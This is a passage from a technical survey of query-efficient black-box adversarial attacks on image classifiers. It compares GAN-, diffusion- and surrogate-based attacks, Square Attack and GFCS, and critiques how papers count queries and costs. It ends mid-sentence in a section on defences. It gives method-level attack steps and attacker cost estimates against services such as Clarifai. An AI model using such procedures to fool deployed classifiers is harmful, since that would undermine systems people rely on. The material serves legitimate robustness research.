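$$\text{FID} = \lVert m_1 - m_2 \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_1 + C_2 - 2(C_1 C_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

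With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, and lower is better. If the feature averages 5 in photographs and 6 in adversarial images, with standard deviations of 2 and 3, the FID is 2.

FID compares sets of images rather than each adversarial image with its original, so an attack that only shuffled the photographs in a set would get the best possible score, zero. LPIPS and SSIM compare pairs of images. LPIPS uses a network's internal features and roughly follows human judgments of similarity, with lower values for more similar pairs. SSIM compares local structure and equals 1 for identical images.

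### Searching a face generator with labels only

Na, Ji and Kim (2022), in *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries*, ran an existing decision-based attack, HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates faces. Their version, Latent-HSJA, looks for a picture that resembles one person but that the target identifies as a chosen other person. It starts from a photograph of the chosen person and moves towards the first one without losing the label:

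1. Use an encoder to turn both photographs into latent codes of 9,216 numbers each.
2. Search along the line between the codes for the point where the target's label changes.
3. Decode many slightly shifted codes near that point and record whether each one keeps the chosen label.
4. Average the shifts, counting those that kept the label as positive and the others as negative, and step in the resulting direction.
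5. Search back towards the first person's code for the boundary, and repeat from step 3.

Step 4 is NES with $+1$ or $-1$ in place of the loss. The attack always keeps an image with the chosen label, so its success rate is 100% by construction, and the results only show how close it gets to the first person. Na and colleagues used 100 test images and measured closeness with LPIPS and SIM, a similarity score from a face-recognition network. These are the results against a classifier that recognizes 307 people:

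| Queries | HSJA on pixels: SIM, LPIPS | Latent-HSJA: SIM, LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.569, 0.287 | 0.719, 0.119 |
| 5,000 | 0.728, 0.132 | 0.797, 0.061 |
| 10,000 | 0.821, 0.067 | 0.811, 0.053 |
| 20,000 | 0.895, 0.029 | 0.819, 0.049 |

Latent-HSJA got about as close in 1,000 queries as pixel-space HSJA did in 5,000, so the GAN saved queries early on. But Latent-HSJA then stalled, and by 20,000 queries pixel-space HSJA was ahead on both measures.

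The comparison also favours Latent-HSJA, because Na and colleagues compared its images with the GAN's reconstruction of the source photograph, but compared HSJA's with the photograph itself. Errors in the reconstruction didn't count against Latent-HSJA. Those errors can't explain the stall, because an image decoded from the source's own latent code would have scored a perfect 1. More likely, the search couldn't find a code that was closer to the source and still kept the chosen label.

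The team also attacked Clarifai's celebrity recognition service, which covers more than 10,000 people. Five runs of about 20,000 queries reached an average SIM of only 0.694. At the team's quoted price of $0.001 per query, each run would cost about $20.

An attacker without a photograph of the chosen person can search randomly generated faces for a starting point. With a GAN trained on the same collection as the 307-person classifier, 1,000 random faces covered 242 of the identities and 40,000 covered all of them. With a GAN trained on a different collection, 1,000 faces covered 183.

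### Querying between denoising steps

A diffusion model's denoising steps give an attacker several places to intervene. The attack that Chen and colleagues published in November 2026 is score-based and uses Stable Diffusion 2.0, which denoises a compressed code of the image with guidance from a text prompt. For each photograph, the attacker

1. encodes the photograph and runs the last $T$ denoising steps in reverse, which gives a noisy code that the model can turn back into the photograph
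2. adjusts the code with a score-based attack, which decodes trial versions, sends them to the target and returns a small change after at most $Q$ queries
3. removes one step's worth of noise, using a prompt that names the true class
4. repeats steps 2 and 3 until the noise is gone, makes a last adjustment and decodes the result.

The attack makes one adjustment before the denoising and one after each of its $T$ steps, so it uses at most $(T+1)Q$ queries. With the default $T = 5$ and $Q = 120$, the maximum is 720.

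The team tried six score-based attacks in step 2. The most effective, ZOsignSGD, works like NES, but along each of 30 random directions it compares the current code with a point on one side of it, whereas NES compares points on both sides. Its objective is to raise the log probability of the most likely wrong class.

Denoising tends to undo these adjustments, because the prompt pulls the image back towards its true class. Chen and colleagues therefore tested two ways of changing the guidance. In adaptive-target guidance, the attacker spends one query per step to find the leading wrong class and adds a pull towards it. The noise that the model removes becomes

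$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\varnothing} + w\,(\epsilon_{\text{true}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing}) + s\,(\epsilon_{\text{wrong}} - \epsilon_{\varnothing})$$

Here $\epsilon_{\varnothing}$ is the noise predicted without a class prompt, and the other two are the predictions for the true and wrong classes. The weight $w$ is 2.5, and $s$ sets the strength of the added pull. Target-search guidance keeps the original formula but slightly alters the numbers that encode the true-class prompt. Finding a useful alteration takes up to 61 extra queries per step.

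### Better images, but fewer queries?

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers. The table gives results for ZOsignSGD and for APA-GC, the most effective transfer attack in the comparison. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Most queries per image | Average accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
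| None (clean images) | – | 89.4% | 57.8 |
| APA-GC | 0 | 17.7% | 72.0 |
| Diffusion attack, no guidance | 360 | 21.3% | 59.4 |
| Adaptive-target, $s = 1.5$ | 365 | 14.6% | 62.8 |
| Adaptive-target, $s = 2.5$ | 365 | 11.7% | 67.5 |
| Target-search | 665 | 15.4% | 60.1 |
| Diffusion attack, no guidance | 720 | 12.1% | 59.6 |
| Adaptive-target, $s = 2.5$ | 725 | 6.1% | 67.4 |

An accuracy of 12.1% corresponds to a success rate of about 86% on images the classifiers originally classified correctly. The clean images already have an FID of 57.8 because the reference set contains different images. The unguided attack with 720 queries raised FID by 1.8 above this baseline, while APA-GC raised it by 14.2.

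APA-GC sent no queries to the target, so this comparison shows the benefit of using 720 queries but can't show whether the diffusion model saves any. With those queries, the attack improved on APA-GC by 5.6 percentage points of accuracy and produced much cleaner images. With 360 queries and no guidance, it was less effective than APA-GC. The transfer results are also averages over many surrogates, so an attacker with a well-matched surrogate could do better than 17.7%.

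The team didn't test an ordinary pixel-space query attack, so their results can't show that the diffusion attack saves queries. Square Attack averaged only a little over 200 queries in Krone and colleagues' ImageNet tests. Those tests used other classifiers and a perturbation bound, but they give no reason to think that the diffusion attack needs fewer queries. Moving Square Attack into the diffusion model's latent space didn't help much either. With 720 queries, it left the eleven classifiers at 24.1% accuracy, twice as high as ZOsignSGD did.

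Adaptive-target guidance saves queries compared with the unguided attack, but it lowers image quality. At $s = 2.5$, it reached a slightly lower accuracy with 365 queries than the unguided attack did with 720, and raised FID from 59.6 to 67.5. Adaptive-target guidance alone, without adjustments to the code, had little effect and left ResNet-50 at 85.2% accuracy. Target-search guidance preserved image quality, but with ZOsignSGD the extra queries would have been better used to adjust the code.

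Intervening between steps mainly saves computing time. When the team instead used the whole budget on the first noisy code and fully denoised every trial before querying the target, the attack took four to five times as long at similar accuracy and FID.

The team adapted Latent-HSJA to the same diffusion model and ran it against ResNet-50. It reduced accuracy to 37.9% with 360 queries but, oddly, only to 45.2% with 7,200. Their own unguided attack reduced accuracy to 20.8% with 360 queries and 10.3% with 720. Latent-HSJA's images lie on the decision boundary, and many return to their original class when the attacker saves them as 8-bit files. The comparison therefore partly measures sensitivity to rounding, which an attacker could reduce by stopping slightly beyond the boundary. Latent-HSJA also receives only labels, whereas the unguided attack receives probabilities.

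On four adversarially trained classifiers, the unguided attack with 720 queries reduced average accuracy from 83.2% to 9.6%, compared with 16.5% for APA-GC. Adding adaptive-target guidance lowered accuracy to 5.5%. The attack was no harder on these classifiers than on ordinary ones, probably because adversarial training usually covers only small pixel changes.

*Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models* (Wang and Cullina, 2026) uses a diffusion model to attack targets that return only labels. The attack adds random noise to the image's code, estimates the denoised image in one step and queries the target with it. Once a noise pattern changes the label, the attack refines the pattern to stay closer to the original and then denoises fully. If full denoising restores the original label, the attack starts another pass from the result with weaker noise. The default settings allow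 five passes, each with up to 50 noise patterns and 50 refinement queries, so the search takes at most about 500 queries, plus a few checks.

### Keeping the original photograph

Decoding a latent code rarely reproduces a photograph exactly, so attacks that output the decoded image lose detail even before they change anything. Khine, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, avoid this by adding only the difference between two decoded images to the original photograph $x$:

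$$x' = x + G(z) - G(z_s)$$

Here $z_s$ is the photograph's code and $z$ is the code the attacker changes. When the two are equal, $x'$ is exactly the photograph, and errors common to both decoded images cancel. The method, LGC, uses an ordinary autoencoder trained on ImageNet.

The search comes from CGBA, a decision-based attack on pixels. The attacker uses the labels of random samples around a boundary point $z_b$ to estimate which direction leads further into the adversarial region. They then search along a semicircle that bends in that direction and whose diameter is the line from the photograph's code $z_s$ to $z_b$. A point on the semicircle at angle $\psi$ from the diameter is $\lVert z_b - z_s \rVert \cos\psi$ from $z_s$, so at 60 degrees the distance is half the original. Each new boundary point is therefore closer to $z_s$ than the last.

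Khine and colleagues argue that LGC also doubles the number of search dimensions, from $k$ to $2k$. Their theorem shows that the set of all differences $G(z) - G(z')$ has at most $2k$ dimensions when both codes can vary. But in an attack on one photograph, $z_s$ is fixed, so the attacker searches a shifted copy of the decoder's outputs, which has at most $k$ dimensions. The advantage is that this copy passes through the photograph.

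LGC is easier to compare with pixel attacks because its evaluation includes the $\ell_2$ distance from the original photograph. The table gives mean distances on ImageNet, with 200 images or image pairs per classifier.

| Attack and target | Queries | LGC | CGBA | HSJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 7.3 | 23.0 | 29.0 |
| Untargeted, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 2.4 | 9.5 | 4.7 |
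| Untargeted, ViT | 1,000 | 11.0 | 13.2 | 28.6 |
| Untargeted, ViT | 10,000 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 1,000 | 65.9 | 88.5 | 61.9 |
| Targeted, ResNet-50 | 10,000 | 12.8 | 77.9 | 21.6 |

In untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, LGC saved queries. After 2,500 queries, its mean distance from the original images was 3.9, smaller than any other attack's after 10,000. On these images, a distance of 2.4 means that pixel values typically change by about 1.6 steps on the 0–255 scale.

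On the vision transformer (ViT), LGC led at 1,000 queries but lost its lead over CGBA by 2,500. Its images still had better LPIPS scores at 10,000 queries (0.010 against 0.019), so its remaining advantage was in appearance rather than in queries or distance.

For targeted attacks, the sixfold reduction in distance reported in the paper's conclusion is relative to CGBA, which barely improved between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Compared with HSJA, the reduction was about 1.7-fold. The targeted attack may also use information that a black-box attacker lacks. When the starting code doesn't produce the chosen label, the attacker adjusts it by gradient descent on a classification loss, but the paper doesn't specify which classifier supplies the gradient.

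The same autoencoder also worked on photographs of places and on faces. In the comparison on faces, Latent-HSJA's scores come from the 2022 paper, which measured SIM with a face-recognition network. Khine and colleagues describe SIM as structural similarity, so the SIM scores may not be comparable. By LPIPS, LGC stayed closer to the original in identity attacks at every query budget, with 0.007 against 0.061 at 5,000 queries. But in gender classification, Latent-HSJA was ahead at 1,000 queries (0.052 against 0.111), so a face-specific generator may still help when queries are few.

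### Editing the scene

In September 2026, Song and colleagues searched over written editing instructions instead of latent codes. In each round, a language model that can read images proposes three edits to the photograph: a new background, different weather, and a change of material or colour. An image-editing model makes each edit, and the attacker queries the target with the results. The language model receives the scores and refines the most successful idea in the next round, while the attacker also tries combining edits. When the target makes a mistake, the language model checks that the main object is intact and the edit is plausible. Both models are general-purpose, so the attack needs no training.

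With a limit of 100 queries, the attack succeeded on 77.9% to 97.7% of images across eight classifiers, and successful attacks averaged 6 to 14 queries. CG-Attack succeeded on 13% to 52%. MCG succeeded on 82.6% of images on ResNet-50, with an average of 4 queries, but on 21% to 53% on the other classifiers.

These are the lowest query counts of any unrestricted attack in this section, but the attacker could change the whole scene, while CG-Attack and MCG had to keep their changes small. Images edited to fool one transformer had an average similarity of 0.78 to their originals, compared with 0.94 for MCG and 0.98 for AdvFlow. Their FID was 61, far above AdvFlow's 23 but below MCG's 76. Much of the saving in queries therefore comes from being allowed to make larger changes.

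The claim of realism depends mostly on the language model, which Song and colleagues use both to propose edits and to judge them. As one safeguard against edits that introduce another object, they count an attack as a failure if the instruction names a different ImageNet class and the target then predicts that class.

The edits also carry over to other photographs. The team applied instructions that had fooled the same transformer, unchanged, to 21,500 new photographs of the same classes. The transformer misclassified 36.7% of the results, which seems to include photographs it would have got wrong anyway. The error rate was still 27.5% with instructions found without the guided search, so fairly ordinary changes of scene probably account for much of the effect.

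## Do learned priors beat simpler attacks when costs are counted alike?

Most papers on learned priors summarize an attack by its average number of queries. That average depends on how the researchers treat failed attacks, and it omits all the resources the attacker used before the first query. A reduction in queries also means little if the baseline is weak. The hardest baselines to beat are attacks that use a surrogate's gradient without further training, and Square Attack, which needs no surrogate.

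### How the treatment of failures changes a result

Suppose an attack stops after at most $Q$ queries per image, succeeds on a share $s$ of the images and averages $q$ queries on those successes. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues average over successes only, so they would report $q$. *GRAPE* (2026), which tests a general optimization method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, counts each failure as $Q$ queries and would report $sq + (1-s)Q$.

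Huang and Zhang used a rule between these two for TREMBA. If $s_{\max}$ is the highest success rate of any attack in the comparison, the figure for attack $i$ is

$$\tilde{q}_i = \frac{(s_{\max} - s_i)\,Q + s_i q_i}{s_{\max}}$$

An attack pays the limit only for its shortfall against the most successful attack.

In the untargeted test on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier, TREMBA had the highest success rate, 42.73%, so its average of 2,528 queries includes no charge. AutoZOOM succeeded on 33.70% of images, and its reported average of 14,870 does include one. If the table uses the stated formula with the stated limit of 50,000, AutoZOOM's average over its successes is

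$$q = \frac{0.4273 \times 14{,}870 - 0.0903 \times 50{,}000}{0.3370} \approx 5{,}460$$

TREMBA's saving is then 54%, while the reported figures suggest 83%. The table applies the same calculation to other attacks in the test.

| Attack | Success rate | Average as reported | Average over successes | Average with every failure charged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREMBA | 42.7% | 2,528 | 2,528 | 29,700 |
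| TREMBA, optimized start | 41.6% | 4,994 | 3,730 | 30,800 |
| AutoZOOM | 33.7% | 14,870 | 5,460 | 35,000 |
| NES | 32.2% | 24,521 | 16,160 | 39,100 |
| P-RGF | 22.4% | 25,818 | 3,810 | 39,700 |
| Trans-P-RGF | 20.9% | 27,222 | 3,390 | 40,300 |

When queries from failed attacks are counted, TREMBA uses only 15% fewer queries than AutoZOOM, because both attacks use most of their queries on images where they never succeed. Trans-P-RGF moves from last place to second when failures are excluded, but it succeeded on only half as many images as TREMBA, and probably on the easier ones. Optimizing TREMBA's starting code raised its average query count over successes by 47%, a smaller increase than in the reported average, which nearly doubled.

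TREMBA leads under all three rules on CIFAR-10, but on the defended ImageNet classifier the order depends on the rule. AutoZOOM's reported 14,605 queries on that classifier correspond to about 3,950 per success, and TREMBA's reported 5,985 to about 5,260. AutoZOOM therefore needed fewer queries when it succeeded, but it succeeded on 38.8% of images, compared with 49.6% for TREMBA.

The formula also changes the comparison in the small test on Google Cloud Vision, where the limit was 500 queries. Trans-NES's reported average of 114 queries corresponds to about 4 per success, fewer than TREMBA's 8, though Trans-NES succeeded on fewer images.

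Some papers, including AdvFlow, average query counts only over images on which every attack in the comparison succeeded. This keeps an attack from looking less query-efficient because it also succeeded on harder images. But it discards those harder images, and adding one weak attack to the comparison can change every attack's average.

### Means, medians and limits

A few long attacks can dominate the mean query count. *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) tests an attack that moves a small group of candidate perturbations towards the most promising ones. On one ImageNet classifier, its median was 30 queries and its mean over successes was 227. Counting each failed attack (1.2% of the total) as 10,000 queries, the limit, raises the mean to 344. On the same classifier, Square Attack averaged about 197 queries over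 successes and failed on 0.3% of images, which raises its mean to about 226 when failures are counted the same way. The newer attack therefore needed 15% more queries on average over successes, and 52% more with failures included.

Which attack looks better can depend on the query limit. *GSBA^K* reports that, in untargeted attacks under a tight perturbation threshold, Square Attack succeeded on 27.3% of images within 1,000 queries and the paper's own geometric attack on 28.2%. Within 30,000 queries, the rates were 65.5% and 85.4%. Some attacks can't finish under a low limit. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes one that uses 8 queries on each pixel, so 5,000 queries cover only 625 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image.

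Iteration counts are not a substitute for query counts either. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* (2025) notes that Square Attack tries one candidate per iteration, while the optimization methods it is compared with try ten.

### What a query count leaves out

Before the first query of an attack, the attacker may have to pay for

- surrogates that recognize the target's classes, which are free if someone has published suitable ones and otherwise need a training run each
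- training data, such as the 49,000 images that TREMBA's ImageNet generator learned from
- training the prior itself, which took 72 hours for one of Ma and colleagues' simulators
- retraining, which TREMBA needs for every new target class, and which other priors may need for a new dataset
- queries to the target, if the prior learns from its outputs.

TREMBA doesn't need retraining for every perturbation bound. The generator that Huang and Zhang trained at a bound of 0.03125 still did better than the other attacks at 0.02 and 0.04.

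Researchers have objected since these attacks first appeared that query counts ignore these costs. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) noted that savings from substitute models leave out the computation needed to train them, which is especially large for ImageNet. *Superpixel Attack* (2025) makes the same point, and Song and colleagues (2026) found that many attacks with priors still depend on surrogates or extra training.

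Preparation can be worth its cost if the attacker reuses it. Spread over $N$ images, a preparation cost $C$ adds $C/N$ to each attack. If a query costs $p$ and the prior reduces the average from $q_0$ queries to $q_1$, the preparation pays for itself once

$$N > \frac{C}{p\,(q_0 - q_1)}$$

Training the simulator in Simulator Attack took 72 hours, which would cost \$144 at an assumed \$2 an hour for a graphics card. On a CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet under the $\ell_\infty$ bound, the attack averaged 466 queries, compared with 611 for Bandits. At Clarifai's 2018 price of \$0.0024 per query, it would save \$0.35 per image. The savings would cover the training cost after about 410 images, or more if the attacker also had to train the 14 classifiers that the simulator learned from.

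Targeted attacks can recover the cost of training much sooner. To make VGG19 classify images as tench, TREMBA needed 853 queries on average, while CombOpt, the combinatorial search without a surrogate, needed 9,767. That saves \$21 per image, so a generator that also cost \$144 would pay for itself after seven images. But each generator serves only one target class, so an attacker who wanted all 1,000 ImageNet classes would spend \$144,000 on generators and have to attack more than 6,700 images to recover it.

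These sums assign every query the same cost. In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) let costs differ between queries in decision-based attacks and modify existing attacks to minimize the total cost. Their changes reduced it by up to 40% in some settings. An attacker may also weigh queries and computation differently because the target's owner can observe queries but not training.

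Several people can also share the preparation. *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026) compares users who pool their queries to build a stand-in for a platform's classifier with users who each run a targeted Square Attack alone. With a budget of 500 queries per user, a group of 37 did better than the individuals. However, the individuals used a margin loss, and Square Attack may need fewer queries for targeted attacks with a cross-entropy loss, which could narrow the gap.

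### Using a surrogate's gradient directly

An attacker who already has a surrogate can use its gradient at the current image as a guess at the target's gradient, without training a generator on the surrogate.

P-RGF, which Cheng, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the gradient from finite differences along random directions, much as NES does, but tilts each direction towards the surrogate's gradient. If $v$ is that gradient scaled to length 1 and $r_i$ is a random unit direction perpendicular to it, the attacker queries along

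$$u_i = \sqrt{\lambda}\, v + \sqrt{1-\lambda}\; r_i$$

A larger $\lambda$ makes the attack rely more on the surrogate and less on chance. The best value depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient matches the target's. The attacker doesn't know this, so P-RGF estimates the match during the attack.

SimBA tries one fixed pattern at a time instead of estimating a gradient. The patterns can be single pixel values or low-frequency waves. Later versions use a surrogate to choose them. SimBA-ODS uses the gradients of random combinations of the surrogate's class scores as its patterns. SimBA++ favours pixels where the surrogate's gradient is large and periodically tries a transfer attack. LeBA extends SimBA++ by also adjusting the surrogate to match the target's outputs.

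### GFCS: the gradient first, then a small random search

Lord, Mueller and Bertinetto (2022), in *Attacking Deep Networks with Surrogate-Based Adversarial Black-Box Methods Is Easy*, argued that these attacks trust the surrogate too little. Their own attack, GFCS (Gradient First, Coimage Second), starts with the surrogate's gradient and turns to random directions only when it fails. At each image, the attacker

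1. computes the gradient of a surrogate's margin loss and scales it to length 1
2. queries the target after a step of length 2 along that direction and, if its loss doesn't improve, after an equal step the other way
3. tries the next surrogate's gradient if neither step helped
4. once no surrogates are left, tests random combinations of a surrogate's class-score gradients in the same way until one helps
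5. keeps the successful step and starts again from step 1.

The attacker shortens the total change whenever it exceeds the $\ell_2$ bound. For step 4, they draw a weight $w_c$ between −1 and 1 for each class score $f_c$ of the surrogate and use the direction

$$\frac{\nabla_x \sum_c w_c f_c(x)}{\big\lVert \nabla_x \sum_c w_c f_c(x) \big\rVert}$$

Near any given image, a network is roughly linear. A linear function with 1,000 outputs can respond to at most 1,000 independent directions in its input, whose span is called its coimage. An Inception-v3 image has 268,203 pixel values, so the search in step 4 leaves out more than 99% of the dimensions. The search works only if the target responds to much the same directions as the surrogate, a condition any small search space must meet.

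Lord and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on 2,000 ImageNet images per classifier, with a limit of 10,000 queries and ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. The table gives median queries and success rates.

| Attack | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-RGF, original settings | 128, 99.95% | 62, 100% | 282, 99.25% |
| P-RGF, new settings | 48, 99.9% | 16, 99.95% | 90, 99.0% |
| SimBA-ODS, original steps | 117, 99.45% | 91.5, 99.65% | 275, 95.1% |
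| SimBA-ODS, steps ten times longer | 15, 99.65% | 11, 99.9% | 36, 98.5% |
| SimBA++ | 30, 100% | 5, 100% | 59, 99.4% |
| LeBA | 8, 100% | crashed | 27, 99.45% |
| GFCS | 6, 99.9% | 4, 99.85% | 18, 98.6% |

GFCS had the lowest median on every classifier, with no trained generator. On ResNet-50, its lead over SimBA++ was within the margin of error.

The settings mattered as much as the choice of attack. Longer steps alone reduced SimBA-ODS's median on VGG-16 from 117 queries to 15, and new settings reduced P-RGF's from 128 to 48. Under the original settings, GFCS would have appeared to need roughly a twentieth as many queries as either attack. Lord and colleagues also corrected the competitors' code for cases where the surrogate and target took images of different sizes, so their baselines were stronger than the published versions.

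LeBA's query count may leave out queries used in training. Before the test, Lord and colleagues ran LeBA in training mode on 1,000 separate images to fit its surrogate to the target. If each of those attacks took 30 queries, SimBA++'s median on VGG-16, training would add 15 queries for each of the 2,000 test images, raising LeBA's count from 8 to about 23.

### Does GFCS show that networks are alike?

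Lord and colleagues also ran GFCS without its random search, so the attack gave up once no surrogate gradient helped. On VGG-16, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 58.6%, but the median stayed at 6 queries. The success rate fell to 75.9% on ResNet-50 and 38.3% on Inception-v3. The median on VGG-16 could stay the same, even with failures counted, because it doesn't depend on how badly the attack does on the harder half of the images. Lord and colleagues prefer medians because a few very long attacks distort means, but this ablation shows that medians should be reported with success rates.

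With four surrogates instead of one, gradients alone succeeded on 98.7% of images for VGG-16, 96.5% for ResNet-50 and 80.2% for Inception-v3. The random search still helped, but on images that needed both parts of the attack, it used roughly ten times as many queries as the gradient steps. In targeted attacks with four surrogates, more than half of the 1,000 images needed the random search at least once.

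Lord and colleagues conclude that the surrogates and targets are, in an important sense, very similar. The low query counts support this for the classifiers they tested, which were all convolutional networks trained on the same images. The similarity is looser than the median query count suggests, since one surrogate's gradient stopped providing useful directions on 41% of the VGG-16 images and 62% of the Inception-v3 images. The attacker also needs surrogates with the target's class labels, which an open-set attacker may not have.

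In one experiment, they built a learned prior by collecting surrogate gradients from many images and extracting the main directions in which these varied. They then had SimBA search those directions. The learned directions beat single pixels but did no better than low-frequency waves, and GFCS was far more efficient than either. General knowledge about gradients thus gave no advantage over a hand-designed prior, while a gradient computed for the image under attack did help. TREMBA's encoder and CG-Attack's flow also take the attacked image as input, so this result doesn't count against them.

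Lord and colleagues compared GFCS with P-RGF, variants of SimBA, LeBA, a combination of P-RGF with SimBA-ODS's directions, and Square Attack. None of these attacks searches a trained generator. LeBA comes closest to using a learned prior, because it trains its surrogate further. Lord and colleagues left out TREMBA because its design is tied to the $\ell_\infty$ norm and it needs a separate generator for each target class.

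GFCS's median of 6 queries can't be compared with TREMBA's average of 88 on VGG19, because one is a median and the other a mean, and the targets and surrogates differ. GFCS also had a looser bound. Its perturbations could have an $\ell_2$ length of up to $\sqrt{0.001d}$, enough to change every pixel value by 0.0316, while TREMBA's main test limited the change in each value to 0.03125. GFCS could therefore use every perturbation allowed in that test, as well as many others, such as large changes concentrated in a few places.

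### Square Attack: a baseline without a surrogate

Square Attack uses random search, one of the simplest optimization methods. The $\ell_\infty$ version begins by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each with its colour channels randomly raised or lowered by $\epsilon$. The attacker then repeats these steps:

1. Choose a square at a random position, with a side length that shrinks over the course of the attack.
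2. Choose at random, for each colour channel, whether to raise or lower the values inside the square by $2\epsilon$, and clip the result to the perturbation bound.
3. Query the target, and keep the change only if the margin loss falls.

After clipping, nearly every pixel value differs from the original by exactly $\epsilon$, the most the bound allows. Andriushchenko and colleagues had observed that successful perturbations usually have this form, so the attack doesn't use queries to test smaller changes. NES instead builds its perturbation in many small steps.

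The starting size of the squares is the only free setting. If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the attacker halves the area after 10, 50, 200 and 1,000 iterations and four more times after that, so the last squares are 3 pixels wide. The attack makes quick progress with large squares, then makes corrections with smaller ones.

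In untargeted ImageNet attacks, Square Attack reduced the average number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with SignHunter, the strongest earlier attack under the same norm. At a bound of 0.05, it averaged 73 queries on a ResNet-50 with a 100% success rate, and 197 on Inception-v3 with a 99.7% success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues also proved that a related random search converges on smooth functions, but one assumption of the proof doesn't hold directly for the squares the attack uses.

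Square Attack uses a hand-designed prior rather than a learned one. Convolutional networks are unusually sensitive to stripes and uniform squares, and its designers built that knowledge into the search. Lord and colleagues describe this as transferring empirical knowledge about what fools such networks. Reusing that knowledge takes no extra work, but it may suit other architectures less well. In Krone and colleagues' tests, Square Attack's median query count was about three times as high on a vision transformer as on Inception-v3.

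Researchers still use it as the reference. *Power Homotopy for Zeroth-Order Non-Convex Optimizations* includes it as a strong specialized baseline and reports that it succeeded on all 100 test images from each of three datasets. *Random Logit Scaling*, from July 2026, calls it very powerful and query-efficient.

### How surveys and benchmarks rank the attacks

In *Back in Black*, Mahmood and colleagues collected published results and asked when comparisons between papers are fair. They recorded whether a successful attack had to cause a misclassification, stay within a query limit and stay within a perturbation bound. One paper reported a 100% success rate on Inception-v3 for the ZO-ADMM attack, and another reported 92.2% for Square Attack. But ZO-ADMM's rate counted any misclassification, however large the change, while Square Attack had to stay within an $\ell_2$ bound, so the two rates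 don't show which attack is stronger.

For untargeted ImageNet attacks with an $\ell_\infty$ bound of 0.05, the survey lists averages of 27 queries for TREMBA, 73 for Square Attack and 328 for P-RGF. All three succeeded on every image, so the averages don't depend on how failures are counted. TREMBA and P-RGF attacked a ResNet-34 and Square Attack a ResNet-50, so the gap between 27 and 73 is only suggestive. If TREMBA does save 46 queries per image, that saving was worth \$0.11 at Clarifai's price, and a generator that cost \$144 would pay for itself after about 1,300 images.

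BlackboxBench gives a better comparison because Zheng and colleagues ran the attacks themselves. They rebuilt 29 query-based attacks, 16 of them score-based, from the same four parts: a starting point, a query, a rule for proposing a change and a rule for accepting it. This way, the code for any two attacks differs only where the methods differ. They tested each attack on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and on 1,000 ImageNet images, one from each class. The rankings were nearly the same across five random samples of ImageNet.

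On undefended classifiers, the leading score-based attacks all used surrogates. Zheng and colleagues rank MCG first for both untargeted and targeted attacks, and describe P-RGF's results as remarkably close. CG-Attack also reached high success rates with few queries, as did BASES, Cai and colleagues' method of reweighting an ensemble of surrogates. Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best attack that estimates gradients without a surrogate.

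MCG and CG-Attack train a generator, while P-RGF and BASES use their surrogates directly. Both kinds of attack did well, so much of the advantage probably comes from having a surrogate at all. Results from AdvFlow, which has a trained prior but no surrogate, support this. It eventually reached a high success rate but needed many more queries than the leading attacks.

The advantage of surrogates was smaller under the tightest perturbation bound, 1/255. Zheng and colleagues write that the four attacks with surrogates outperformed the others at every bound, but they report a 31% success rate for both MCG and Square Attack at this one.

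The published overview and the curves of success against queries use a ResNet-50 as the target, which may make MCG look better than it usually is. In Song and colleagues' tests, MCG did far better against a ResNet-50 than against any other classifier. The benchmark also leaves out NATTACK, TREMBA, Meta Attack and GFCS, so we can't tell from it whether TREMBA's generator needs fewer queries than GFCS, which uses the same surrogates directly.

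## What happens to the savings when the target is defended or monitored?

Most of the comparisons so far used an undefended target model that returned exact scores and answered every query. The target's owner can change any of these conditions. Adversarial training leaves fewer perturbations that fool the model. Noise in the inputs or outputs corrupts the loss differences that NES relies on. Stateful detection compares incoming queries with earlier ones and flags near-copies, or the accounts that send many of them. A service can also return less information, such as a label without scores.

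### Adversarial training leaves less to find

A learned prior can shorten a search, but it can't find an adversarial example if none exists within the perturbation bound. In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues ran targeted attacks on defended ImageNet classifiers, with a bound of 0.03 and a limit of 100,000 queries. Successful attacks on adversarially trained ResNet-50s took about as many queries as those on an ordinary one, but far fewer attacks succeeded. The defence also lowers accuracy on clean images, from 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 to between 43% and 63% for the adversarially trained ones.

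Adversarial training also makes ordinary surrogates less useful, as TREMBA's failures with undefended surrogates showed. Zheng and colleagues explain that adversarially trained classifiers are most sensitive to spatial frequencies that ordinary classifiers largely ignore, so perturbations built for one kind rarely fool the other.

MCG held up best among the score-based attacks. Across all the defences in this test, which included adversarial training, noise and altered outputs, its success rate was only 10% to 15% lower than on the undefended ResNet-50. This is the best evidence that a learned prior can stay useful against a defended target. But one of the two adversarially trained classifiers was trained to resist changes of only 1/255, and the attacks could make changes nearly eight times as large. In Yin and colleagues' own test on defended classifiers, MCG saved few queries or none.

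### Noise makes each query less informative

Suppose two NES queries along some direction would return losses that differ by 0.01, and a defence adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 to each loss. The error in the difference then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.05 = 0.071$, seven times the difference itself. The attacker gets even the sign right only 56% of the time. Averaging $M$ repeats of the pair divides the error by $\sqrt{M}$. To shrink it to half the true difference, which makes the sign right about 98% of the time, the attacker needs

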